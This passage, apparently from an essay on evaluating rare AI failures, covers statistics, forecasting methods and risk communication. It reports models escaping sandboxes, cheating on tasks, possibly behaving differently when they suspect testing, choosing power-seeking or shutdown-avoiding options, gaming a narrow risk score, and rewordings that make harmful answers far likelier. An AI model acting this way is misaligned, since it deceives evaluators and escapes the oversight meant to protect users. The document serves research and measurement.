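| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.2 points (−0.9 to 1.3) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0 points (0.7 to 3.3) |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 36 points (34 to 38) |

Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 failed in about 56 and 59 scenarios respectively, so the test is no reason to prefer either model. Anthropic would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 percentage points.

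The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 is less certain than the interval suggests. Including Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested five models, which form ten pairs, and some pair may appear to differ by chance. Flater describes a correction that raises the confidence level to the power of one divided by the number of comparisons. For ten comparisons, 0.95 becomes 0.995, and the interval still excludes zero. However, if the 1,800 scenarios were variations on 100 templates, with a correlation of 0.2 within each template, the design effect would be 4.4 and the interval would widen to between −0.7 and 4.7 points, which includes zero. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 would still be at least 31 points.

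If the models all faced the same scenarios, a paired comparison would be more informative. It leaves out scenarios in which both models failed or both behaved well. If Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 failed together in 50 scenarios, the comparison would rest on the 6 in which only Mythos 5.2 failed and the 9 in which only Opus 5.5 failed. Outsiders could make this comparison if Anthropic published the result for each scenario.

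Even a clear difference applies only to the scenarios tested. Mythos 5.1 escaped in 21% of these scenarios, but made no attempt to leave the sandbox in Anthropic's earlier simulations of the cybersecurity incidents. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, which could explain part of its low rate.

Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, has published the rates at which models cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, followed by models including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. The rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Neither that article nor Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the number of runs.

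The percentages give some indication of how many runs there were. With one run in each of the 25 scenarios, the lowest possible rate above zero would be 4%. If every model had the same number of runs in every scenario and the rates are simple shares of runs, 0.8% and 4.1% are both possible only with at least 29 runs per scenario, or 725 per model. With 725 runs each, GPT-6.2 Astra would have cheated in 6 and Fable 5.2 in 30. If the runs were independent and the two models were equally likely to cheat, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 14,000 times.

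One scenario could account for almost all of the difference between Fable 5.2's 30 cheating runs and GPT-6.2 Astra's 6. Fable 5.2 could have cheated in all 29 runs of that scenario and once in another, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 6 of its 29 runs of the same scenario. If one scenario in 25 produces this much cheating, the exact confidence interval for the share of such scenarios in general is 0.1% to 20%. Another set of 25 might include several such scenarios, or none.

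Grok 4.7's average cheating rate of 50.9% can't come from just one or two scenarios. Even if it cheated on every attempt in some scenarios, it would have to cheat in at least 13 of the 25 to reach that average.

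## Forecasting failures that testing is too small to reveal

Anthropic's monitors counted failures that had already happened. Other failures are too rare to turn up in testing at all, yet common enough to matter once a model has many users. If a model fails independently with probability p on each query, the chance of at least one failure in N queries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model fails on average once in a million queries, an evaluator who runs 10,000 tests has a 1% chance of seeing the failure. Over a million queries the chance is 63%, and over a billion the model would fail about 1,000 times. The evaluator would need about 3 million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

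### What a clean record says about the future

In practice the evaluator does not know p and has to average over its possible values. The simplest way is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of n clean runs is 1 ÷ (n + 1), and the chance of n + m clean runs is 1 ÷ (n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m runs will be clean when the first n were:

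(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

After n clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next n runs is almost exactly one half. After 10,000 clean tests, for example, the chance is about 50% over the next 10,000 runs and 99.999% over the next billion.

The answer depends heavily on the prior. The prior behind the Jeffreys interval gives 29% instead of 50%. An evaluator who starts with a 10% belief that the failure is impossible, and spreads the other 90% uniformly, gets about 1 in 2,200. Ten thousand clean tests fit all three priors, so anyone relying on the lowest figure needs some other reason to think the failure may be impossible, such as the model having no access to the files it might delete.

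Software engineers reached this limit decades ago. Some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. This requirement prompted Littlewood and Strigini to write *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), according to their later paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They argued in 1993 that often no one can show that software meets such a requirement, even when it does. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Under the uniform prior, a system that has run that long without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour takes three times as long.

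*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, although the standard also notes that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

A language model can answer test queries much faster than an aircraft can accumulate flying hours, but its tests also have to cover far more use. If a model answers a billion queries a day, three billion tests without a failure would show only that it fails less than about once a day.

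### Extrapolating from near misses

To forecast failures that testing is too small to reveal, an evaluator has to record more than whether each test passed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close each query comes to causing a failure, much as the FDA looks for milder liver injuries in drug trials. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

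Their measure is the elicitation probability, the chance that a model's response to a particular query shows the unwanted behaviour. A language model's output is partly random, so a model may refuse a request at first and comply on the fiftieth attempt. If an evaluator draws 100 responses to a query and 3 contain dangerous instructions, the query's elicitation probability is about 3%. If the evaluator had drawn only one response, it would probably have been a refusal and the test would have been recorded as a pass.

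The next step is to rank the test queries and keep the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities, since most of the risk usually comes from the worst queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then fit a straight line to the ten scores:

ln(share of queries at or above the score) = a × score + b

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel, the share of values above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with the way language models improve predictably with more training. The analogy is some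 evidence that these scores have a Gumbel tail, but it is not proof.

Finally, they extend the line to rarer queries. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for the score gives the level that one query in n should reach:

score = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

Suppose that in 1,000 test queries the line passes through an elicitation probability p of 2 in a billion for the top 1% of queries and 1 in 22,000 for the top 0.1%. Between those points, −ln p falls from 20 to 10. If the line stays straight, −ln p halves again with every tenfold increase in queries.

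| Number of queries | −ln p | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25 | 29% |

None of the 1,000 test queries would be likely to produce a failure, but extending the line to 100,000 queries predicts that the worst will fail about 8% of the time. This forecast is quite uncertain even if the tail is perfectly straight, because the slope is estimated from ten points and has a standard error of about a third of its value. Raising or lowering the slope by one standard error, with the value at 1,000 queries held fixed, gives forecasts from 2% to 21%.

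The same line gives the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%, and the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once. That chance can be high even when no query is dangerous by itself, as in the one-in-a-million example above.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. A version of Claude without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked it against the results for up to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model, which assumes that the scores of all queries follow a bell curve and predicts the extremes from their mean and standard deviation.

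The table converts the reported average errors from powers of ten into factors. An error of 10 means that the forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Error of the tail method | Error of the log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query's chance of producing a set harmful sentence | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries likely to produce a key harmful word | 6 | 4,500 |
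| Chance of at least one such sentence in 10,000 to 500,000 queries | 19 | 330 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 12,600 |

The tail method was clearly better than the log-normal model, which does badly because ordinary queries make up nearly all of the data and so determine its mean and standard deviation. The log-normal model also underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method, and for safety an underestimate is usually worse than an overestimate. When the number of test queries rose from 100 to 1,000, the tail method's error for the worst query fell from a factor of about 105 to about 22, while the log-normal model barely improved.

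An average error of 47 is still large. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The paper itself reports 72% for its worst-query forecasts. If the 72% and the average error of 47 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,500 on average.

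The fourth row of the table comes from a test of misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. In each question, one option had the model seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option had an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal model. Both numbers appear in the summary. But a forecast is most useful when no test prompt has yet pushed the probability above 50%, and in those cases the errors were 14 and 18 points, a much smaller advantage.

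Most of the chemical and biological forecasts concerned one exact sentence, because the researchers could calculate its probability directly from the model's probabilities for each word. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words, so in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked for a key term anywhere in the response. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that the worst test query would remain the worst. The forecasts predicted 75% of the cases in which the highest probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in deployment. This experiment was the most realistic, but it never extrapolated beyond 10,000 queries.

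### Measuring probabilities too small to sample

Estimating a low elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes many responses. An evaluator who samples 500 responses has a 95% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates such probabilities with 500 responses by sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model.

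The technique, importance sampling, corrects for the change of model by giving each response a weight:

weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe copy

Suppose the unsafe copy gives harmful answers in 100 of 1,000 responses, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The estimated rate of harmful answers for the original is then 100 × 0.0001 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The researchers make the unsafe copy by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, which makes it less likely to refuse. On harmful requests and on questions that invite flattery or invented facts, their estimates matched those from direct sampling, though the researchers used 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

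They also showed that testing each request only once can miss many that sometimes produce harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most likely words. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The AI judge that graded the answers could have caused some of that increase, because even rare false flags add up over 10,000 attempts. Results for another model, Olmo-3-7B, suggest that false flags explain only a small part of the increase. Only 17.9% of requests produced a flagged answer from Olmo after 10,000 attempts, which would limit the judge's false positive rate to about 1 in 50,000 if errors were spread evenly over requests. If the judge is equally accurate on Llama's answers, false flags explain at most 18 of the 74 percentage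 points. Importance sampling does not remove these errors, because it relies on the same judge.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a US non-profit, studied a version of the problem in which the inputs vary at random instead, and the model always gives its most likely next word. ARC estimated how often a particular word comes out, for words with probabilities as low as one in a billion. One approach, a form of importance sampling, searches for inputs that trigger the word. Another extrapolates from the model's internal activity. It splits each of n recorded activity patterns into two parts and recombines the parts into n² artificial patterns, which is valid only if the two parts vary independently. In ARC's own comparison, importance sampling did best and both approaches beat direct sampling.

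*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows how much that ranking depends on the scoring method. For the rarest words, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. ARC's measure of error is infinite for a zero estimate, so ARC first adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu devised a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

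They also tried splitting, which estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of likelier steps. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, can be treated as nine successive steps with a one-in-ten chance each. At each step, the program keeps the activity patterns closest to producing the target word, copies them, varies the copies slightly and measures what share get closer still. Multiplying these shares gives the estimate. On very small models with one to four layers, splitting usually did better than ARC's recombination method when over- and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because its estimates tend to be too high, which may make it suitable for checking for catastrophic failures.

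In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and study how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes a whole passage that is very hard to read. Their program cuts a story at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours difficult text. The program gradually strengthens this bias, then weights the results to correct for it.

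The researchers compared the results with 4.2 million stories generated directly, using the same total amount of generated text. Direct generation produced few or no examples of the most difficult text. The biased method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower, with much narrower intervals relative to the estimates. But when the researchers doubled the length of the runs, some of the lowest estimates changed by almost their full value, so those are probably reliable only to the nearest power of ten. Many of the rare stories consisted of one syllable repeated dozens of times, to which the model assigned quite a high probability even though no person would write it.

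Reading difficulty suits this method because it varies smoothly, so the program can measure whether a story is getting closer to the target. For failures that either happen or don't, such as deleting protected files, Dorman and colleagues say the evaluator first has to find a smoother measure that rises as the failure gets closer to happening.

Two recent papers try to make estimation more practical. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the unsafe copy by sampling only from the original model and repeatedly shifting effort towards partly written responses that seem likely to end in failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for evaluators who cannot see a model's internal workings. It notes that OpenAI's simulation of deployment, which estimates how common behaviours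 would be on realistic prompts, loses resolution when events are rare enough.

### When the assumptions fail

Sampling methods that seek out failures may be dangerous even in a test, because they deliberately produce many severe failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, prefer extrapolation for this reason. They have also carried out the most thorough independent test of Jones and colleagues' method.

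The method assumes that the test queries include the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures in use. If a dangerous kind makes up a share s of all queries, the chance that m test queries contain none of it while n deployment queries contain at least one is

(1 − s)^m × [1 − (1 − s)^n]

A kind of query that makes up 1 in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from 1,000 tests but present among 100,000 deployment queries. The line fitted to the test results then describes only the other queries, and the forecast may be much too low. This can happen because the deployment set is larger, even if both sets come from the same source, and a change in the source makes it worse. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. The typical forecast error was a factor of about 57 when the test and deployment prompts came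 from the same mixture, and about 5,200 when the test prompts came only from the mildest group and the deployment prompts from the others.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, for eleven models from two families. The forecast was too low for all eleven. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear relation to model size.

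This was a harsh test because each forecast used only 44 prompts, fewer than half the number in the original paper's smallest test set. The "tail" of ten prompts was therefore almost a quarter of the data. Using more prompts did not simply fix the problem. In a separate analysis with one small model and a similar score, forecasts for sets ten times as large as the test set were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000.

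That pattern suggests a failure of the method's other main assumption, that the tail is straight. The forecast is too low if the highest scores rise faster than the line, and too high if they level off, perhaps because the score has a natural ceiling. Even when the tail is straight, fitting the line to the ten highest scores tends to make forecasts slightly too high. An earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, calls this the safety-favourable direction. The bias fits Jones and colleagues' finding that they overestimated the worst query more often than they underestimated it. However, an evaluator can't treat it as a safety margin, because a kind of query missing from the evaluation can easily outweigh it.

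Angell and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They had another AI model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, measured the risk of all 7,725, and used 30% of them to predict the worst risk among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. The two sets were similar in size, and because the split was random, almost every request had at least one rewording in the set used for prediction. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on new kinds of requests.

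Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model instead of the forecast. They train it so that a line fitted to a small set of prompts correctly predicts its worst results on a larger set. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A first attempt on the toxic prompts also seemed to work, but the trained models turned out to answer most ordinary questions with strings of asterisks. The risk score covered only the first word of each response, so it had improved even as the models became useless. A gentler version left the models working normally and cut the squared error by a factor of about 3.

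All these forecasts also assume that nobody is choosing queries to make the model fail. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model, a possibility they did not study. Angell and colleagues' results show how much an attacker could gain by rewording a question. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 model had about a 1 in 1.1 million chance of giving a harmful answer. For the worst of 25 rewordings that asked for the same thing, the chance was 19%. An attacker who found that rewording would need about five attempts on average, compared with about a million for the original question.

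## How readers understand "rare", "low" and a stated interval

An evaluator can calculate an interval correctly and still mislead people with the words around it. Most of what researchers know about this comes from medicine leaflets, which list how common side effects are. In 1998 the European Commission gave five everyday labels fixed meanings for describing these frequencies. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reproduces the definitions.

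| Label | Share of patients affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

A failure seen twice in 10,000 runs would be "rare" by these definitions. But the exact interval for its rate runs from 0.24 to 7.2 per 10,000, so the failure could also be "very rare", and the label "rare" doesn't show that uncertainty.

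### What patients take "rare" to mean

Büchter and colleagues pooled ten randomised trials in which people read a short leaflet about a drug and then estimated how probable its side effects were. Some readers saw the frequency of side effects in words and others saw it in numbers. People who read "common" gave estimates 35 percentage points higher than those who read the equivalent number. For "rare" the gap was 10 points, although the official range for "rare" is less than a tenth of a point wide.

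*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes an experiment in which 120 patients taking statins estimated how likely side effects were. Their average estimate for a "common" side effect was 34.2% when they saw the word and 8.1% when they saw a number. For a "rare" one, the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. Officially, "rare" means at most 0.1%, so the average estimate was at least 180 times too high with the word and more than 20 times too high with the number.

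In the trials that reported how many readers answered correctly, only 9% to 50% gave the correct number just after reading it. The errors were therefore not confined to a few people, although a few large errors can inflate an average. If 96 people in 100 correctly answered 0.04% and the other four guessed 50%, the mean would be 2%.

Another experiment, in *Risk communication in clinical trials*, avoided the difficulty of writing down very small percentages by showing participants a frequency and asking them to choose its label. Only 24% called 1 in 4,000 "rare", its label in the European scheme, and 34% called it "uncommon". For 1 in 200, which is officially "uncommon", 45% chose "common". People seem to expect each of these words to describe something more frequent than regulators do.

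Two British research groups ran all ten trials, and in nine of them participants had to imagine that they needed the drug. Participants answered straight after reading, so the trials measure first impressions. People's expectations for themselves may also differ from the percentage they write down. *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets* surveyed 1,003 adults in England using descriptions that combined a word with a number. About 45% thought a "common" side effect was likely or very likely to happen to them, compared with 5.8% for a "rare" one.

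An evaluator who writes "rare" to reassure the public may therefore alarm it. The word can also make a failure sound less important than it is, because regulators designed the scheme for risks per patient. If a model answers a billion queries a day, an officially "rare" failure happens 100,000 to a million times a day.

The evidence slightly favours natural frequencies over other numerical formats. These are counts out of a stated group, such as "2 in 10,000 patients". *Regulatory Interventions* reports a study of 187 people in which such counts improved accuracy, compared with words, for the overall risk and for two of four side effects. In a study of 134 people, exact counts did better than ranges, again for the overall risk and two of four side effects. Two web experiments suggested that some readers also understand counts better than percentages. These are small studies with partial effects,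 but a count also helps an evaluator by showing the denominator.

Relative figures are more likely to mislead readers. In 1995, media reports and letters sent to British doctors warned that newer contraceptive pills increased the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking the pill, and many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed. The absolute increase was 0.014 percentage points, or about 1 in 7,000. If a model fails once in 10,000 runs and its successor fails twice, the developer could cause similar confusion by announcing that failures have doubled.

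### Probability terms in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, also gives words fixed meanings. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed sentences based on its 2007 report to 223 people from a university community in Illinois. One group saw the sentences alone. Another could open a table of the official definitions at any time, and two more saw a range of percentages beside each term. All participants estimated the probability that the IPCC meant each term to convey.

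| Term | Official meaning | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers placed the extreme terms too close to the middle of the probability scale, so they overestimated small probabilities here too. When the terms appeared without numbers, the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

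The table of definitions hardly helped. People also gave the lowest and highest probabilities that each term could mean. These ranges fell entirely within the official ones in 6% of cases without the table and 14% with it. A glossary at the back of a safety report would probably not help much more.

Putting the range in the sentence worked better, and a later study of more than 11,000 people in 24 countries confirmed this. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most participants took "very likely" to mean about 70%, and adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Even with the numbers, only 40% of answers matched the official definitions. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma that some people may have been unable to suppress their own views about the climate.

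People also interpret a probability word according to how common they think the event is. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* cites a finding that a "slight chance" of rain suggests a higher probability in London than in Madrid. A software engineer and a hospital manager may likewise imagine quite different rates when they read that a model "occasionally" ignores instructions.

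"Low" also has the disadvantage of sounding like a denial. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In the first, participants interpreted "unlikely", "the likelihood is low" and "there is a small probability" as 15% to 19% on average. But when they had to explain a forecast of flooding, 86% of those who read "the likelihood is low" chose a reason why the flood would not happen, compared with 43% of those who read "a small probability". More than half thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues.

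Readers also associated "unlikely" with things that never happen. When participants completed a sentence about an "unlikely" rise in sea level, 61% picked a value outside the range that the climate models produced. An evaluator who has seen a model delete files twice should not call deletion "unlikely", because many readers may conclude that it never happened in testing.

### When weak evidence counts against itself

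Forensic scientists have verbal scales for the strength of evidence, which they measure with the Bayes factor, known in their field as the likelihood ratio. Martire, Kemp and colleagues tested one of these scales on students and online volunteers in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (2013). In the first experiment, 494 people read a summary of a theft trial in which an expert gave evidence for the prosecution. Some read the strength of that evidence as a number and others as the matching label. According to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, the label for a ratio of 4.5 was "weak or limited" and the label for 450 was "moderately strong".

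People who read the number 4.5 became slightly more inclined to think the defendant guilty, as they should, but those who read "weak or limited" became less inclined. Slides from the NSW Public Defenders in Australia suggest the size of the error. Starting from even odds, a ratio of 4.5 should raise the probability of guilt to 82%. The label "weak or limited" instead multiplied the odds by 0.75, which would lower the probability to 43%. The two stronger labels multiplied the odds by only 1.18 and 1.33, instead of 450 and more than 400,000.

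Martire and colleagues call this the weak evidence effect. It appeared again in a second experiment with 411 people, but only for evidence of guilt. They favour the explanation that jurors may expect strong evidence from a prosecution expert, and so take weak evidence as a sign that the prosecution has nothing better.

Readers of safety reports can make the same mistake. If they read that there is "limited evidence" that a model hides its errors, they may take this as evidence that it doesn't, when the evaluator meant that the tests had slightly raised the suspicion that it does. Giving the count instead avoids a label that readers can take to mean the opposite.

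Numbers don't fully solve the problem, because jurors in both formats changed their minds much less than Bayes' theorem requires. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 papers and concluded that they do not show which format jurors understand best. It also points out that the boundaries in verbal scales are arbitrary and differ from one scale to another.

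### How people read an interval

An upper bound on its own is easy to misread. PCAST said that an error rate could be "as high as 1 in 18", and a law professor writing in the Washington Post reported 1 in 18 as the rate itself. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* explains that people reading charts treat an error bar as almost certain to contain the true value, even when it shows only one standard error. They also tend to treat the end of the bar as a sharp cutoff between possible and impossible values. The article suggests bars that fade out gradually, and criticizes several AI companies for not labeling their error bars clearly.

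Readers notice how wide an interval is. In Budescu and colleagues' experiment, some people saw the official range beside "very likely" and others saw a range only five points wide. The second group gave ranges about half as wide as the first group's, 11 points instead of 23. Stating an interval can therefore show readers how precise an estimate is, and if it is left out, they may guess the precision themselves.

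The best evidence I know of suggests that admitting uncertainty reduces trust only slightly. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants who learned that a figure was uncertain trusted it and its source only slightly less, and most of that decrease came from verbal statements of uncertainty rather than numerical ranges. Similarly, in a test with 802 people, Juanchich and colleagues found that readers thought more scientists would agree with a forecast that gave a 10–33% probability than with one that called the same outcome "unlikely". Neither study concerned a company reporting on its own product, where admitting uncertainty might reduce trust more.

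### Probability and confidence

Readers need to know whether experts agree, and an interval alone doesn't show this. *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, gives the example of a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The experts may all agree that it could be anywhere in that range, or some may be sure that it is 0.1 and others that it is 0.9.

Partly for this reason, the IPCC has two scales. Its likelihood terms describe the probability of an event. Its confidence terms, from "very low" to "very high", describe how good the evidence is and how far the studies agree. US intelligence agencies make the same distinction in their analytic standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which defines seven bands of probability, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%), and treats confidence in a judgement separately.

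Two failures in 10,000 runs and 200 in a million give the same estimated rate, 2 per 10,000, but the interval is 0.24 to 7.2 per 10,000 in the first case and 1.7 to 2.3 in the second. Even the second estimate would deserve little confidence as a guide to ordinary use if the test tasks looked nothing like customers' requests, and an interval calculated from the runs would not reflect that difference.

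Critics say that readers confuse the confidence and probability scales. This is understandable, since in everyday English "I'm confident it will rain" means that rain is probable. "Low confidence that the model is dangerous" can mean that the danger is improbable or that nobody has looked hard. To prevent this confusion, the intelligence directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. The IPCC often puts them together. Its 2013 report called 1983–2012 "likely" the warmest 30 years in 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere, with "medium confidence". A reader could easily take "medium confidence" as a correction to "likely". Even so, Future Earth's *Medium confusion* predicted that the panel would keep its conventions because it had invested so much in developing them.

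Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, officials gave President Obama probabilities from 30 or 40% to 95% that bin Laden was in the compound, and Obama found the discussion confusing. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser examined this case in 2015 and argued that a statement of confidence is most useful when it shows how far the estimate might move if new information arrived.

An evaluator can convey confidence without a scale by stating how much new results would change the estimate. If the next 1,000 runs contained one more failure, an estimate based on two failures in 10,000 runs would rise from 2 to about 2.7 per 10,000, while one based on 200 in a million would barely change. This takes more words than "medium confidence", but it is hard to mistake for a probability.

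### What guidance for AI evaluations asks for

In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests (announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark measures. The choice between intervals and standard errors is harmless for ordinary scores, but with two failures in 10,000 runs, an error bar of one standard error reaches only 3.4 per 10,000, less than half the exact upper confidence limit.

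In the companion report on statistical models, Keller and colleagues add that evaluators should disclose the assumptions behind their analysis. For a rare failure, the most important assumption is usually that the runs were independent.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. It tells evaluators to define beforehand what they are measuring and to check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample. But it does not cover how to interpret results, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it leaves out most of the failures discussed here.

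For single incidents, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices on October 16, 2026, aimed at organisations that train or test AI agents. They cover near misses and cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the recommended steps, which include having people verify the key facts, cross-checking with models from a different family, and investigating similar agents for the same failure. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that organisations should, where appropriate, share details with the public as early as feasible.

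These are sensible ways to establish that a finding is real, but none of the ten practices in the National Law Review's list requires stating the number of runs in which the failure could have happened. The definition can change the count because it excludes actions that an attacker induced through hidden instructions. If one of two deletions had such a cause, an evaluator following the definition would report one incident even though a customer had lost files twice.

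An evaluator with two failures can therefore find federal advice on both intervals and incidents, but has to work out how to combine it. In a March report on AI systems already in use, NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for guidance on incident monitoring, so more advice may follow.

### A specimen statement

Suppose an evaluator has confirmed two cases in 10,000 runs in which a model deleted protected files. A poor summary might read:

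> In extensive testing, the model rarely deleted protected files (0.02% of runs). Both cases were isolated, and we have high confidence that the risk to users is low.

A better one, with invented details, would be:

> In 10,000 test runs, the model twice deleted files that we had told it to keep. Two reviewers separately read both transcripts and confirmed the deletions in the disk records. Every run gave the model an opportunity to delete protected files, and our grading software caught all 30 deletions that we planted among the transcripts to test it. Both failures came from one of our 400 task templates, in which the disk was almost full. We ran that template 200 more times, and the model deleted protected files in 9 runs (4.5%, 95% interval 2% to 8%). When we freed space on the disk, it did so in none of 200 runs. The result is consistent with a true failure rate on these tasks of about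 0.2 to 7 per 10,000 runs (exact 95% interval, treating the runs as independent), but the real uncertainty is greater because both failures came from one template. We did not test tasks longer than an hour, or users who try to make the model delete files. We do not know how often customers' disks are almost full, so these figures do not show how often customers would lose files.

The count replaces both "rarely" and "extensive testing", which could mean 500 runs or 5 million. It comes first because a journalist may quote only one sentence. The percentage was correct, but 0.02% could come from 2 failures or 2,000. For a general audience, the evaluator could give the interval as 2 to 72 in 100,000, which avoids fractions of a failure.

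The second paragraph states whether the finding is real, which the poor version omits. It also states that all 10,000 runs belong in the denominator. If the model had been able to delete files in only 1,000 of them, the rate would have been ten times as high. The planted deletions show that the software catches at least 90% of failures like those (the one-sided 95% limit), so it is unlikely to have missed many similar cases.

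The evaluator no longer calls the failure "isolated", because the auditors' standard would require proof of that, and the extra runs showed that the failure happens regularly when the disk is almost full. The evaluator reports those runs separately because they repeat a template chosen for having failed. Adding them to the original 10,000 would raise the overall rate to 11 in 10,200, but that figure would depend mainly on how many times the evaluator decided to repeat the template.

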